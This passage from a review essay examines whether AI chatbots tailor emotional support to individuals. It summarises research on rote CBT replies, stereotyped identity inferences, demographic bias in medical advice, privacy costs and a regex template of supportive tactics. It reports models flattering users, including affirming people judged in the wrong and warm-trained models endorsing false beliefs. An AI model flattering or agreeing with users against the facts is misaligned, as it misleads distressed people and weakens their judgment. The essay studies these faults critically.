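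The finding on one-size-fits-all help belongs to the first group. The models kept to textbook CBT regardless of what the client brought. In several sessions, a model labelled completely different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a standard CBT term for seeing things as all good or all bad. One psychologist complained of "generic and rote definitions pulled from self-help books". The models also lost track of thoughts clients disclosed early in a session. Another psychologist said they "imposed solutions without asking for additional context".

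In one simulated session, a client from the Global South wrote that she had broken her family's rules, that her mother now knew everything, and that it saddened her to see her mother hurt. The model replied that other people's actions or words don't define her worth. This would comfort many people, but the client was sad for her mother and hadn't said that she felt worthless. She had stated what mattered to her, so a better reply wouldn't have needed any theory about people from the Global South.

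Another client wrote of feeling lonely and depressed. The model said it couldn't provide the help the client needed and advised talking to a professional or a trusted person. Developers often train models to make such referrals, and for many users they are reasonable. But this client was distressed about rejection and abandonment, and a psychologist pointed out that the reply was one more rejection. The reply also gave no crisis number.

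The study has some strengths that most ratings of AI replies lack. In the 110 self-counselling sessions, the judge was also the person seeking support, and so knew when advice missed the point. The psychologists read whole sessions rather than single replies.

The evidence is weaker on how common these faults are. Brown University's *New study* (2025), a press release on the research, calls the violations systematic, but the findings are types and examples, without a rate for each. The reviewers knew they were judging AI. Some of the 15 violations would also apply to any friendly chatbot, because the study counted phrases such as "I understand" as deceptive when a model used them.

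The simulation also put the models at a disadvantage because each client message in the transcripts answered the human counsellor, so a model that asked a good question would never have received a reply. The 27 sessions are therefore a poor test of collaboration, though they do fairly test whether a model used what the client had already said. The models are several generations older than those in use in December 2026, and newer ones may well keep better track of a long conversation.

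Iftikhar and colleagues considered the objection that the prompts were to blame, since a model told to deliver CBT will tend to do so. They replied that relying on better prompts favours people who know enough about therapy and AI to write them. One peer counsellor could steer a model back when it went wrong, but a distressed person with no training might not notice the mistake. That is a good reason not to leave the problem to users, but developers might still be able to fix it for everyone, for example by training a model to ask about the client's situation before choosing a technique.

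### Professional guidance on chatbots

The American Counseling Association's 2014 code predates ChatGPT by eight years. The association plans to address AI mostly in separate guidelines, which it can update without reopening the whole code. Lynn Linde, its chief of professional practice, told NBCC that the revised code will be shorter and that the guidelines will cover subjects that change quickly, including AI.

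In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory warning people not to rely on chatbots and wellness apps for psychotherapy or psychological treatment. The warning leaves room for everyday comfort and encouragement, which most people would not call treatment.

Other guidance concerns clients who see a therapist and also confide in a chatbot. Gavazzi (2026), in *Ethics and Psychology*, summarizes an article by G. Im in *American Psychologist* that advises psychologists to prepare for this. Im treats misinformation and sycophancy as documented risks, and cultural bias and damage to the relationship with the therapist as emerging concerns. The article proposes a repeating cycle of five stages, in which a psychologist builds up knowledge and other resources, watches for signs of risk, appraises the risk, takes first steps to manage it, and then asks for feedback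 and uses it.

In practice, a therapist might ask Martin whether he has discussed his job search with a chatbot, and what it advised. If it told him to lean on his wife, the therapist knows enough to see the problem. Im's article is conceptual, with a worked example, so it doesn't show that the approach prevents harm. The approach also can't help people who have no therapist.

### Human counsellors fall short too

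One objection is that professional standards describe ideal counsellors, and real ones often fall short. For example, Kuyken and colleagues (2005) had 115 mental health practitioners write a case formulation for the same client. The practitioners largely agreed on the client's problems but agreed less on the underlying causes. Only 44 percent of the formulations were at least good enough. A confident but mistaken formulation could be worse than none, since it would lead the counsellor away from advice that helps most people.

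Therapists can also fail to notice that their help isn't working. Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) asked therapists to predict which of 550 clients would end treatment worse off than they began. Forty did, but the therapists had predicted it for only three clients and were right about one of them.

Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Therapy as an NLP Task*, looked for human lapses in the kind of text-based support a chatbot might replace. Three psychologists assessed 27 sessions by human peer counsellors and 27 AI versions of those sessions. The human counsellors often made too much small talk or shared their own experiences inappropriately. A counsellor who answers a client's story with their own has also stopped attending to the client. Even so, the psychologists found the humans more empathic and collaborative overall, and the AI more faithful to CBT technique.

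The peer counsellors had only 25 to 40 hours of training, so the study provides little evidence about licensed therapists. But it suggests that people with modest training can respond to the individual, at least when they have an hour or more of conversation. That much time gives them a large advantage over the crisis responders in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, who had to answer a short text from a stranger.

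Fit can still matter despite these failures. But they mean that a chatbot's replies should be compared with what an ordinary counsellor typically says, rather than with the code of ethics. They also suggest that a chatbot, like a therapist, needs a way to discover its mistakes. The simplest is to ask the person whether the advice makes sense for them.

Counsellors and chatbots also differ in accountability. The American Counseling Association uses its code as the basis for handling complaints against members, so a client who receives careless advice from a member can complain to the association. Chatbots do not belong to such a body, though their developers could adopt similar rules.

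Supportive replies probably don't all need to meet a counsellor's standard, either. Someone who complains to a chatbot about a rude customer may want a sympathetic word, which a friend could offer without first asking about their past. The counselling view is much more convincing when a reply recommends an action, especially one that is hard to undo. If Martin only wanted to grumble about application forms, the chatbot could simply agree that they are miserable, but it should find out what his wife knows before telling him to confide in her.

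## The view that tailoring brings its own risks

A chatbot that tailors its support to a person needs information about that person. It can guess from a few cues, take the person's account at face value, or gather a lot of private information. People who are cautious about tailoring think each of these can leave the person worse off than a decent general reply would.

### Guessing who the person is

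People who tell a chatbot about a bad week rarely state their age, race or income, but their name, dialect and hobbies hint at them. In a model's training text, these cues are associated with certain groups, and those groups with particular tastes, troubles and advice. The model learns both associations, so a cue can change its reply even when nobody has mentioned a group. Researchers call this implicit personalization. The reply can seem tailored to the user when it is based on little more than a group average.

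In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used 14,000 scripted conversations to study whether three small open models infer a user's group from stereotyped cues. The scripted user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends. Some conversations mentioned neutral items such as bread, and others mentioned items stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup. The researchers then applied a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from the numbers inside the model. For Google's Gemma 2, the probe classed the user as Asian 7.4 percent of the time after neutral conversations and 98.8 percent of the time after conversations full of stereotypically Asian items. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 percent.

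A user would struggle to notice that a model had inferred their identity from stereotypes. When the scripted user asked directly about their own race, gender, age or class, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2 percent of its answers. But when the user asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Stating an identity at the start reduced the effect but did not remove it. When users gave their gender and then talked about hobbies stereotypically associated with another gender, the probe detected the wrong gender in Llama up to 38.6 percent of the time.

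In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) checked whether such cues change a model's recommendations. They wrote 50 conversations in matched versions, with cues for nine groups or with none, and ended each by asking for five films. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while cues associated with White users did not change any model's recommendations. One possible reason is that a model's default recommendations already resemble those it would give a White user, so only other users get a visible adjustment.

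These two experiments show that the mechanism exists, but they can't show that it harms people in distress, because film recommendations from small models are very different from grief counselling.

### When a label changes the advice

The largest test of whether a label alone can change serious advice comes from medicine. In 2025, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's background (*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*). The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. They suggested advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further testing for patients with low incomes.

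The result closest to emotional support comes from *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which reports that the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ patients than for other groups, and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified the differences. The ratio doesn't show how many patients this would affect, and Mount Sinai describes the changes as occasional. Still, a patient who comes in with a sprained wrist and gets a psychiatric referral for this reason has received advice based on their demographic group.

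Early research on supportive replies examined a simpler risk, that models might be less kind to some groups. In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer real Reddit posts about mental health and scored the replies with automatic measures of empathy. Replies to posters whom GPT-4 guessed to be Black scored 2 to 15 percent lower than replies to posters who seemed White or whose race it couldn't guess. For posters it guessed to be Asian, the gap was 5 to 17 percent.

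But those posts may have differed in more than race. Human replies on Reddit showed a similar gap, which could reflect prejudice, the subjects people wrote about, or both. So Gabriel and colleagues also took 11 posts that gave no hint of the author's identity and added signs of race and gender. GPT-4's combined empathy score ranged from 0.47 to 0.55 for the altered posts, compared with 0.53 for the originals. Scores for replies by human crowdworkers varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54. Even in 2024, the better-controlled test gave little reason to think that GPT-4 withheld empathy because of race.

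*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem. The researchers added a short sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White" to the start of social media posts by people in distress, many of them suicidal. Six models answered 16 versions of each post, including one with no added sentence. The models recognized suicide risk and offered crisis resources at almost the same rate across identities, but their explanations of why the person was suffering varied.

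One writer was worried about rent, among other troubles. When the writer said "I'm White", the model's reply mentioned "financial worries". When the writer said "I'm an immigrant", an almost identical sentence mentioned "your immigration status" instead, though the writer had said nothing about that status. The second reply was just as sympathetic, but it replaced a problem the writer had with one that immigrants are assumed to have.

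Goel and colleagues counted how often a reply treated a poster's identity as a cause of distress when the post gave no grounds for it. In one of their two collections of posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 8.7 percent of replies to people with marginalized identities and 0.3 percent of replies to people with majority ones. For immigrants, the rate was 34 percent. In the other collection, the rates were 4.6 percent for marginalized identities and 0.5 percent for majority ones. Posts about loneliness with no suicidal content are probably the best guide to everyday support. Across all six models, the rates for those posts were 5.8 percent for marginalized identities and 0.3 percent for majority ones. Immigrants were also among the least likely to receive a resource meant for their group.

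These rates depend on an AI judge, though one of the researchers checked 25 of the replies it flagged and agreed with 24. The added sentence is a more serious problem. People seldom open with "I'm an immigrant" unless it is relevant to what follows, so a human reader might also take it as a hint. An explanation with no support in the post could still be true, but if it is wrong, a reply that asserts it leaves the writer to correct it when they may have little energy to do so.

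### How much a group average is worth

Someone could defend these guesses statistically, since knowing a person's group should improve the guess at least a little if groups differ on average. The earlier job-loss example can show how small that improvement is. In that example, giving everyone the same mix of comfort and advice produced a mean squared error of 100.

Suppose these people belong to two equally large groups, whose ideal shares of advice average 35 and 45 percent. That gap is big by the standards of psychology, but it accounts for only 5² = 25 of the total variance of 100. The other 75 comes from differences within each group. A chatbot that knows the person's group and uses its average reduces the typical error from 10 points to √75, or about 8.7. Asking the person a good question reduced it to about 4.5 in the same example.

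A chatbot that relies on group averages also errs in the same direction with everyone who is unusual for their group, and repeats the error in the next conversation. A woman who wants a plan but keeps getting comfort, because women might want more of it on average, may reasonably conclude that the chatbot isn't listening.

### From fitting a view to agreeing with it

People seeking support give a chatbot their interpretation of events along with the facts, and the chatbot usually has only their account. If it tries to tailor its response to their outlook as well as their circumstances, the easiest way is to accept their interpretation.

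Martin, the depot manager who hadn't told his wife about his job, might write that he'll tell her once he has an offer. A chatbot that remembered his history could answer, "After what she went through in 2009, it makes sense to wait until you have good news." The reply is individualized, since it would make no sense for a man with a different past. But it helps him keep putting off telling her, and the personal detail makes the bad advice more convincing.

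*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily models side with the user. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Eleven models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 percent of these cases on average.

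The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it in an eight-turn chat with either an agreeable model or one that could disagree with them. Those who talked to the agreeable model were afterward about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in disputes from the forum, at up to 62 and 28 percent respectively. People also trusted the agreeable replies more and rated them higher, which gives developers who train on users' preferences a reason to keep their models agreeable.

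Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions, not whether they apologized. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right and had good reason to stand firm. But that problem doesn't affect the forum disputes, where the result was stronger.

One of the experiments also varied the tone, making some replies warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Warmth may still carry risks, however, because training a model to sound warm can also change the content of its replies, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

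Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the answers in real AI conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five models on them. On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. If the user also stated a false belief, the warm models were more likely to endorse it. The researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise answers instead. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone can't explain the errors.

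The two findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of replies but kept the verdict the same, while Ibrahim and colleagues changed the model, which changed its verdicts. The second result matters more for a person in distress, because they are likely to express sadness. However, the second study used questions with checkable answers, and advice about a marriage mostly can't be checked that way.

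Agreement can also vary by group. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, found that the companions agreed with women who stated a belief more often than with men who did, by 19 percentage points. The groups were small and the analysis was exploratory, so the result needs confirmation before it can be relied on.

Both tailored and general replies can be sycophantic, which weakens sycophancy as an objection to tailoring. "You did what was right for you" would flatter almost anyone. Good tailoring can also require disagreement. A counsellor who knows what keeps Martin's problem going has a better reason to question his plan than a stranger does. The danger is tailoring a reply to someone's existing beliefs while neglecting circumstances that might show those beliefs are wrong.

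### The price in private information

To understand Martin, the counsellor had to learn about his marriage, his money, his unemployment in 2009 and a secret he was keeping from his wife. A chatbot would need much the same information, and one with a memory might keep it for years. Some of it is about other people, such as Martin's wife, who never agreed to let a company store an account of her crying over the bills.

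Chatbot users interviewed by Cao and colleagues said that a chatbot's grasp of their situation, and its practical help, led them to share more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may do little to protect their privacy, since most of these users already doubted that the chatbot cared about them. They asked instead for control over when and how a chatbot expresses empathy, and for safer handling of their data. Interviews can't measure how much more people disclose, but the study probably didn't attract mainly people with strong privacy worries, because its recruitment material didn't mention privacy.

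Some tailoring happens without users' knowledge, and they may not like the result. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 people chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, the chatbot adjusted its language style at every turn to match theirs. These participants found it less personal, less satisfying and less adaptive than the other half found a chatbot with a fixed style. By contrast, participants who created their own avatar for the chatbot reported more rapport. The experiment concerned style rather than advice, but it suggests that people value personalization more when they can see and control it.

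A chatbot can limit the loss of privacy by asking only for information that would change its advice. In Martin's case, it would ask what his wife knows and whether he is afraid of her, but not for her name or where he works, and it would not keep a permanent record of his answers.

### When a group fact matters

A reply can also be bad because it ignores who the user is. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used an AI judge to rate real health conversations with and without the user's history. About one in four conversations rated safe without the history were rated unsafe with it.

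Making a model disregard identity is also difficult. Yan and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore demographics sometimes increased stereotyping. When Neplenbroek and colleagues adjusted the models' internal numbers toward "no information" about the user, the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Gabriel and colleagues found a significant racial gap in GPT-4's empathy with every prompt except one that told it to use race, gender and age, though this didn't work reliably for other models.

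Goel and colleagues had more success with instructions they wrote with a clinician. The share of replies that blamed a marginalized person's identity without evidence fell from 1.9 to 0.3 percent in one collection of posts and from 3.6 to 0.8 percent in the other. But the models also mentioned identity much less overall, and some of what they dropped may have been useful. *The Colorful Future of LLMs*, a 2024 study of support for queer youth, hints at what might be lost. One of its evaluators found ordinary ChatGPT replies cold and formulaic but found replies written under special guidance more personal, partly because they sometimes asked follow-up questions.

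Psychologists have long adapted therapy to culture, for example by changing its language, its examples or the family's role. Researchers are now comparing psychologists' adaptations with AI's. *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on CBT, in which the adaptations were judged by how relevant and acceptable they are. These measures are sensible because people tend to abandon help that feels foreign to them, but a technique can feel familiar without relieving distress.

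An AI that adapts to a user's culture also risks assuming that the user has the traits associated with it. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) gives an example of two people describing the same emotional experience. The reply to a woman from a Confucian culture draws on her culture, while the reply to a man from an English-speaking culture focuses on solving the problem. The woman may have wanted the problem solved too. To avoid this mistake, clinicians can use the Cultural Formulation Interview, in which they ask patients how they understand their difficulty and whether their background affects it.

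A chatbot should use facts about a person's group when they bear on what that person needs, and otherwise leave them out. Suppose two women each tell a chatbot that they moved to Britain from Nigeria six years ago and haven't slept since Friday. The first lost her job on Friday, and her visa depends on an employer's sponsorship. She may have only weeks to find a new sponsor, so the usual advice to wait before making decisions could lead to her losing the right to stay. The second is now a British citizen, and her closest friend has stopped answering her messages. A reply about the loneliness of living far from home would be kind, but it probably wouldn't address what is troubling her.

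The chatbot's advice to the first woman should change if she were a citizen too, but its advice to the second should stay the same if she had grown up in Leeds. Swap tests, described later, check for this. In a real conversation, the chatbot has to find out what matters, and it can ask the first woman directly whether her right to stay depends on the job. It has no reason to bring up migration with the second woman. It can ask what she thinks has happened with her friend, and she can mention moving countries if that is relevant.

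## Do AI responses follow a script?

A chatbot has to ask questions to learn about details like a visa or a silent friend. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared the order in which people and language models use supportive tactics, and found that models rarely ask questions when they have only one reply to write. The template they found is the best evidence that AI replies share a fixed form. Therapists who have read chatbots' replies closely provide better evidence on whether the advice itself is general.

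### Ten tactics

The researchers drew up a list of tactics from earlier work on empathy and social support, then revised it while reading real replies. Coders can point to each tactic in the text, so they don't have to judge how understanding a reply seems overall. The examples below are invented replies to a man whose partner of six years has just left him by text message.

| Tactic | Letter in the template | Example |
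|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry." |
| Paraphrasing | P | "She ended six years with a text message." |
| Validation | V | "Anyone would be hurt by that." |
| Empowerment | E | "You're stronger than you feel tonight." |
| Advice | A | "Try to keep to your usual mealtimes." |
| Information | I | "Routine helps many people sleep after a shock." |
| Reappraisal | R | "It won't always hurt this much." |
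| Self-disclosure | none | "My husband left the same way." |
| Assistance | none | "I can come over tonight." |
| Questioning | none | "Did you see it coming?" |

The first study used 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. Twenty-seven people with a background in psychology wrote 290 replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 wrote 101 each. Human raters labeled the tactics in the replies.

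The second study used 1,000 other Reddit posts. Its human replies were the top-voted comments of at least 100 words, and its 2,962 AI replies came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the tactics this time because there were too many replies to mark by hand.

In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo and the human writers both used about 5.5 different tactics per reply, but GPT-4 Turbo used nearly the same ones each time. It paraphrased in every reply, gave advice in 96 percent and validated feelings in 90 percent. The human writers favored similar tactics but also used some that the models rarely or never used. For example, 17 percent of the human replies included self-disclosure, compared with none of the AI replies.

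### How the template works

The researchers wrote the template as a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text. Each tactic becomes a letter, and consecutive uses of the same tactic count once, so a whole reply becomes a short string. The template begins like this:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

- `^` marks the start of the reply.
- `X?` allows one emotional expression, or none.
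- `[PV]+` requires at least one paraphrase or validation, and allows any number of them in any order.
- `[XE]?` allows one emotional expression or one empowering remark, or neither.
- `[AIP]+` requires at least one piece of advice, information or paraphrasing, again in any number and order.

If the man receives the first seven examples in the table as a single reply, the reply's string is XPVEAIR. The opening pattern matches X, PV, E and AI, in that order, and leaves only the R unmatched.

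The full template adds two more rounds, each `[VXER]+` followed by `[AIP]+`, so that encouragement alternates with advice. The reply's final R fits the start of the first extra round. The reply still counts as a match because the researchers accepted replies that stop partway through the template, as long as everything up to that point fits.

Suppose a friend writes instead, "Oh no. My husband left the same way. Did you see it coming?" The second sentence doesn't fit the template, because it is self-disclosure and the template requires a paraphrase or validation after the emotional expression.

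Gueorguieva and colleagues measured coverage in two ways. Coverage across replies is the share of all replies that match the template. Coverage within replies is the average share of a matching reply's tactics that the template accounts for. For the reply to the man, the opening pattern covers six of seven tactics, or 86 percent. Both measures are necessary because `^X?` alone would match every reply but account for almost none of the tactics in them.

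| Writer | Replies | Match the opening | Match the full template | Coverage within matching replies (full template) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | | |
| People with psychology backgrounds | 290 | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 101 | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 101 | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 101 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| **Second study** | | | | |
| Reddit commenters | 1,000 | 12% | 6% | 90% |
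| GPT-4o | 962 | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 1,000 | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 1,000 | 62% | 60% | 81% |

The researchers developed the template from the first study's replies, so a good fit there was expected. The second study is a fairer test because it used newer models and new posts, and the template still matched most replies. The drop from 90 percent for Qwen 2.5 to 60 percent for Qwen3 suggests that the pattern can weaken between versions.

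### What a match means

The gap between people and AI depends heavily on which people wrote the replies. Reddit commenters told stories about themselves in 68 percent of their comments, and the template doesn't include such stories. A chatbot would be lying if it told stories like these about itself, so some of the gap comes from a tactic that chatbots ought to avoid. But self-disclosure can't explain the gap in the first study, where few of the human writers disclosed anything and 60 percent of their replies still didn't match the template.

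The template is also fairly loose. To match it, a reply mostly has to acknowledge the person's trouble before giving advice, then alternate between advice and encouragement without interrupting the sequence with a question, personal story or offer of help. Many counsellors would probably approve of acknowledging the trouble first.

Variety among human replies doesn't prove that each person adapts to the support seeker, either. The Reddit comments came from many people, and any one commenter might tell much the same story every time. It would be fairer to compare many replies by one person with many by one model. The human writers in the first study produced about eleven replies each, but the coverage figures combine the replies from all the writers.

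Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that using the same template across different situations implies "some degree of context insensitivity", because the form of the reply ignores some features of the situation. They also point out that models do refer back to what the person wrote, and they compare the replies to clichés rather than to a recorded message.

One of their examples has both a fixed form and general content. The template alone can't detect the general content. GPT-4 Turbo replied to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. It mentioned the game, the rage and the self-harm, then listed six strategies: time limits, breathing exercises, physical activity, positive self-talk, talking to someone and professional help. Most of these would also suit someone who rages at other drivers. The reply included no questions about how the person was hurting themselves or whether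 they were safe.

The method may have made the AI replies more alike than they would be in everyday use. Every model received the same instruction to act as a peer supporter and write 100 to 150 words, while the paid human writers took the role of a close friend and could write as much as they liked. The models had no memory of the support seeker and wrote only one reply to each post. They are also older than today's models. In the second study, the automatic marking had an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.70 out of 1 when checked against the human marking from the first study.

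### What therapists noticed

For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), Scholich, Barr and colleagues had 17 licensed therapists answer two scripted series of messages. One came from a person caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents, and the other from someone with depression and social anxiety who later mentioned suicidal thoughts. Chatbots received the same messages in May 2024. The therapists then read and commented on the replies from ChatGPT and two companion chatbots, Pi and Replika.

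The chatbots made an average of 7.4 suggestions and the therapists 3.0, but the chatbots also wrote more, averaging 1,415 words compared with 393. Per thousand words, the therapists made more suggestions (about 7.6 compared with 5.2), so the chatbots' higher total reflects their greater length. Length can't explain why the chatbots asked for detail less often, an average of 3.4 times compared with 6.6 for the therapists. Per thousand words, the chatbots asked about 2.4 times and the therapists about 17.

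The therapists praised the chatbots for validating and reflecting feelings. They complained mainly that the chatbots gave advice before having enough information. One therapist noted that the person with the girlfriend might have met her last week or three years ago. Another called a suggestion to do relaxing activities "just so generic."

Several therapists wanted suggestions phrased as questions, such as whether the person had considered telling the family what made the girlfriend a good match. This would make the advice less bossy, but it would be more individualized only if the person's answer changed what the AI said next.

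One therapist objected that reasoning with a father would fail in a traditional Asian family, where his word is final. The scenario left the family's culture ambiguous, so acting on this objection risks replacing general advice with an assumption about Asian families. The chatbot could have asked how the family usually settles disagreements.

The therapists also adjusted how direct they were to suit the situation. They generally avoided telling people what to do, but said that if someone was at risk of suicide, they would be direct and ask about plans and means. The chatbots did roughly the opposite, giving firm advice about the family quarrel and vague encouragement in the crisis. This is better evidence of poor adaptation than a count of suggestions, because it shows that the chatbots were too directive in one situation and too hesitant in another.

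The scripted messages stayed the same regardless of the replies, so neither therapists nor chatbots could make use of an answer. The therapists also knew they were reading chatbots' replies, which may have made them more critical.

For *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan and Doherty, 2025), eight professionals, including trainee psychotherapists, crisis volunteers and social workers, played clients like their own in back-and-forth conversations with the chatbot Replika and the mental health app Wysa. They called the care generic and often felt that the chatbots didn't listen. When a social worker playing a client told Wysa about being abused, it offered a grounding exercise, a technique for calming down by focusing on the present. When the same social worker told Replika she had no family or friends, it suggested a video game.

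A calming exercise can help people in distress, but it does not address whether an abused person is safe at home. The professionals could notice this mismatch because they knew their characters' circumstances. But their complaints are weak evidence about current language models, because the tests took place in mid-2023 and Wysa relied partly on scripted content.

### Asking before advising

In the template study's first sample, only 0.9 to 10.9 percent of replies contained a question, depending on the model. That may partly reflect the task, since someone who can write only one reply will never see the answer. Conversations with several turns are a better test.

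In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had four models talk with seven simulated caregivers who had just learned that a relative had dementia. The caregivers differed in personality, resilience and coping style. An AI judge found that the models wrote 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the caregivers. Crisis guidance puts listening before solutions because people in acute distress can take in little at once.

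The judge also counted how often each model began solving problems before exploring the situation. Three of the four models did this only occasionally. GPT-4.1 averaged once per conversation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.7 times. Mistral Medium averaged 4.3 times.

The models also differed in how often they asked questions. GPT-4.1 averaged 1.8 reflections per question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.27, or several questions per reflection. The ratio could be calculated for only two of Mistral Medium's seven conversations, probably because the judge counted no questions in the others. These results make it hard to claim that language models in general don't ask questions. But the sample was only 28 conversations, GPT-4.1 played all the caregivers, and no human supporter did the same task for comparison.

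Small open models seem to adapt their responses less. Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026) found in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* that these models mostly validated and reflected feelings whatever the user needed, even when prompts guided them to choose among validation, questions and alternative ways of seeing the problem. One model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, scored 96 percent on exam questions about CBT, but in practice it chose validation and reflection 66.7 percent of the time and questioning only 7.4 percent.

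Sinha and colleagues also compared how GPT-5.3 and Ash, a chatbot made for mental health, replied to the same message. GPT-5.3 interpreted the user as having "learned to protect others" and proposed breaking the problem down together. Ash asked what made the user feel certain. One example isn't enough to establish how either system usually behaves, but the contrast suggests that chatbots don't inevitably give advice too early.

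### Scores for whole therapy sessions

A full session gives a chatbot time to learn about the person and use what it learns. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026) gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one session of CBT with a chatbot and compared its scores with those of human therapists in 18 earlier studies. The chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations lower overall, but the result depended on which studies it was compared with. Against the six highest-quality studies, the difference was 0.08 and not statistically significant, and against medium-quality studies the chatbot scored 0.52 higher.

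*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the participants were university students, who exchanged an average of 49 messages with the chatbot in half an hour. Graduate students then rated the transcripts on the 66-point scale used for CBT therapists. The chatbot reached 40 points, the usual threshold for competence, in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, while human therapists averaged 40.3, just above the threshold.

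The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills such as empathy, validation and collaboration. It had more trouble identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to their own insights and adapting its techniques to them. This fits the pattern in the therapists' comments, though here the participants were real and the chatbot had time to ask questions.

The design may have contributed to the weakness. A second model tracked the time and the conversation and moved the chatbot from building rapport to understanding the problem, then to an intervention and a closing. The raters also knew they were scoring an AI, and they rated written text on a scale meant for recordings.

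Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, similarly found that a chatbot was better at following a procedure than at judging what suited the user. Behavioral activation treats depression by helping people plan rewarding activities. The researchers had a GPT-4o chatbot deliver it to 48 simulated users in seven fixed phases, and ten clinicians rated the sessions. The chatbot completed every phase in every session and averaged 4.03 out of 6, above the satisfactory score of 3. But the clinicians thought it did too little to check whether an activity suited the user and was feasible.

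One simulated user, for example, had lost her job, barely slept and struggled even to shower. A chatbot could complete the planning phase by agreeing with her on a run before breakfast, but she would probably never go. This problem was easy to miss because the simulated users tended to accept whatever the chatbot proposed.

The researchers chose a fixed order of phases because, in early tests, giving the chatbot more freedom made it follow the treatment less faithfully and respond inconsistently. That is reasonable for an established treatment, and it still leaves room to ask whether the plan is realistic.

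The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for human therapists. Seventy-five professionals and trainees rated one AI session and one human session, both in text, and judged the human therapist better. With only one transcript of each, however, the result could reflect an unusually good therapist or an unusually poor AI session.

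### When support goes wrong

Newer models still seem to use certain responses more than others. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 21 short conversations in which the relationship between a user and a chatbot came under strain, which therapists call a rupture. In one, a user flatly rejects the chatbot's suggestion to break assignments into smaller steps. A supporter who keeps to a script is likely to handle this badly, because the usual advice has just failed.

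For each of 21 conversations, each model chose one of ten repair strategies from a therapists' manual and wrote the next message. ChatGPT validated the user's defensiveness in 10 conversations and invited the user to discuss thoughts and feelings in 7. Gemini changed the task or goal in 11. Claude varied more, using eight of the ten strategies. Twenty-two clinicians and trainees, who each considered seven of the conversations, used all ten strategies between them.

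The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the clinicians could combine several strategies in one answer while each model had to choose one. It also compares a group of 22 people with individual models. The clinicians' opinions of the AI messages are more informative. They rated the messages only moderately effective and said the models often moved to problem-solving too soon. But they didn't rate messages by other clinicians, so it isn't clear how much better a human would have done.

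The models were better than the clinicians at naming the type of rupture. All three chose the manual's broad category every time, while the clinicians did so in 73 percent of their answers. But the clinicians also considered what the text left out. One pointed out that a user's short answers could be a sign of withdrawal or just how that person always writes. The models mostly explained their choices by quoting a phrase and matching it to a category, without expressing any doubt.

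## What empathy datasets and ratings can show

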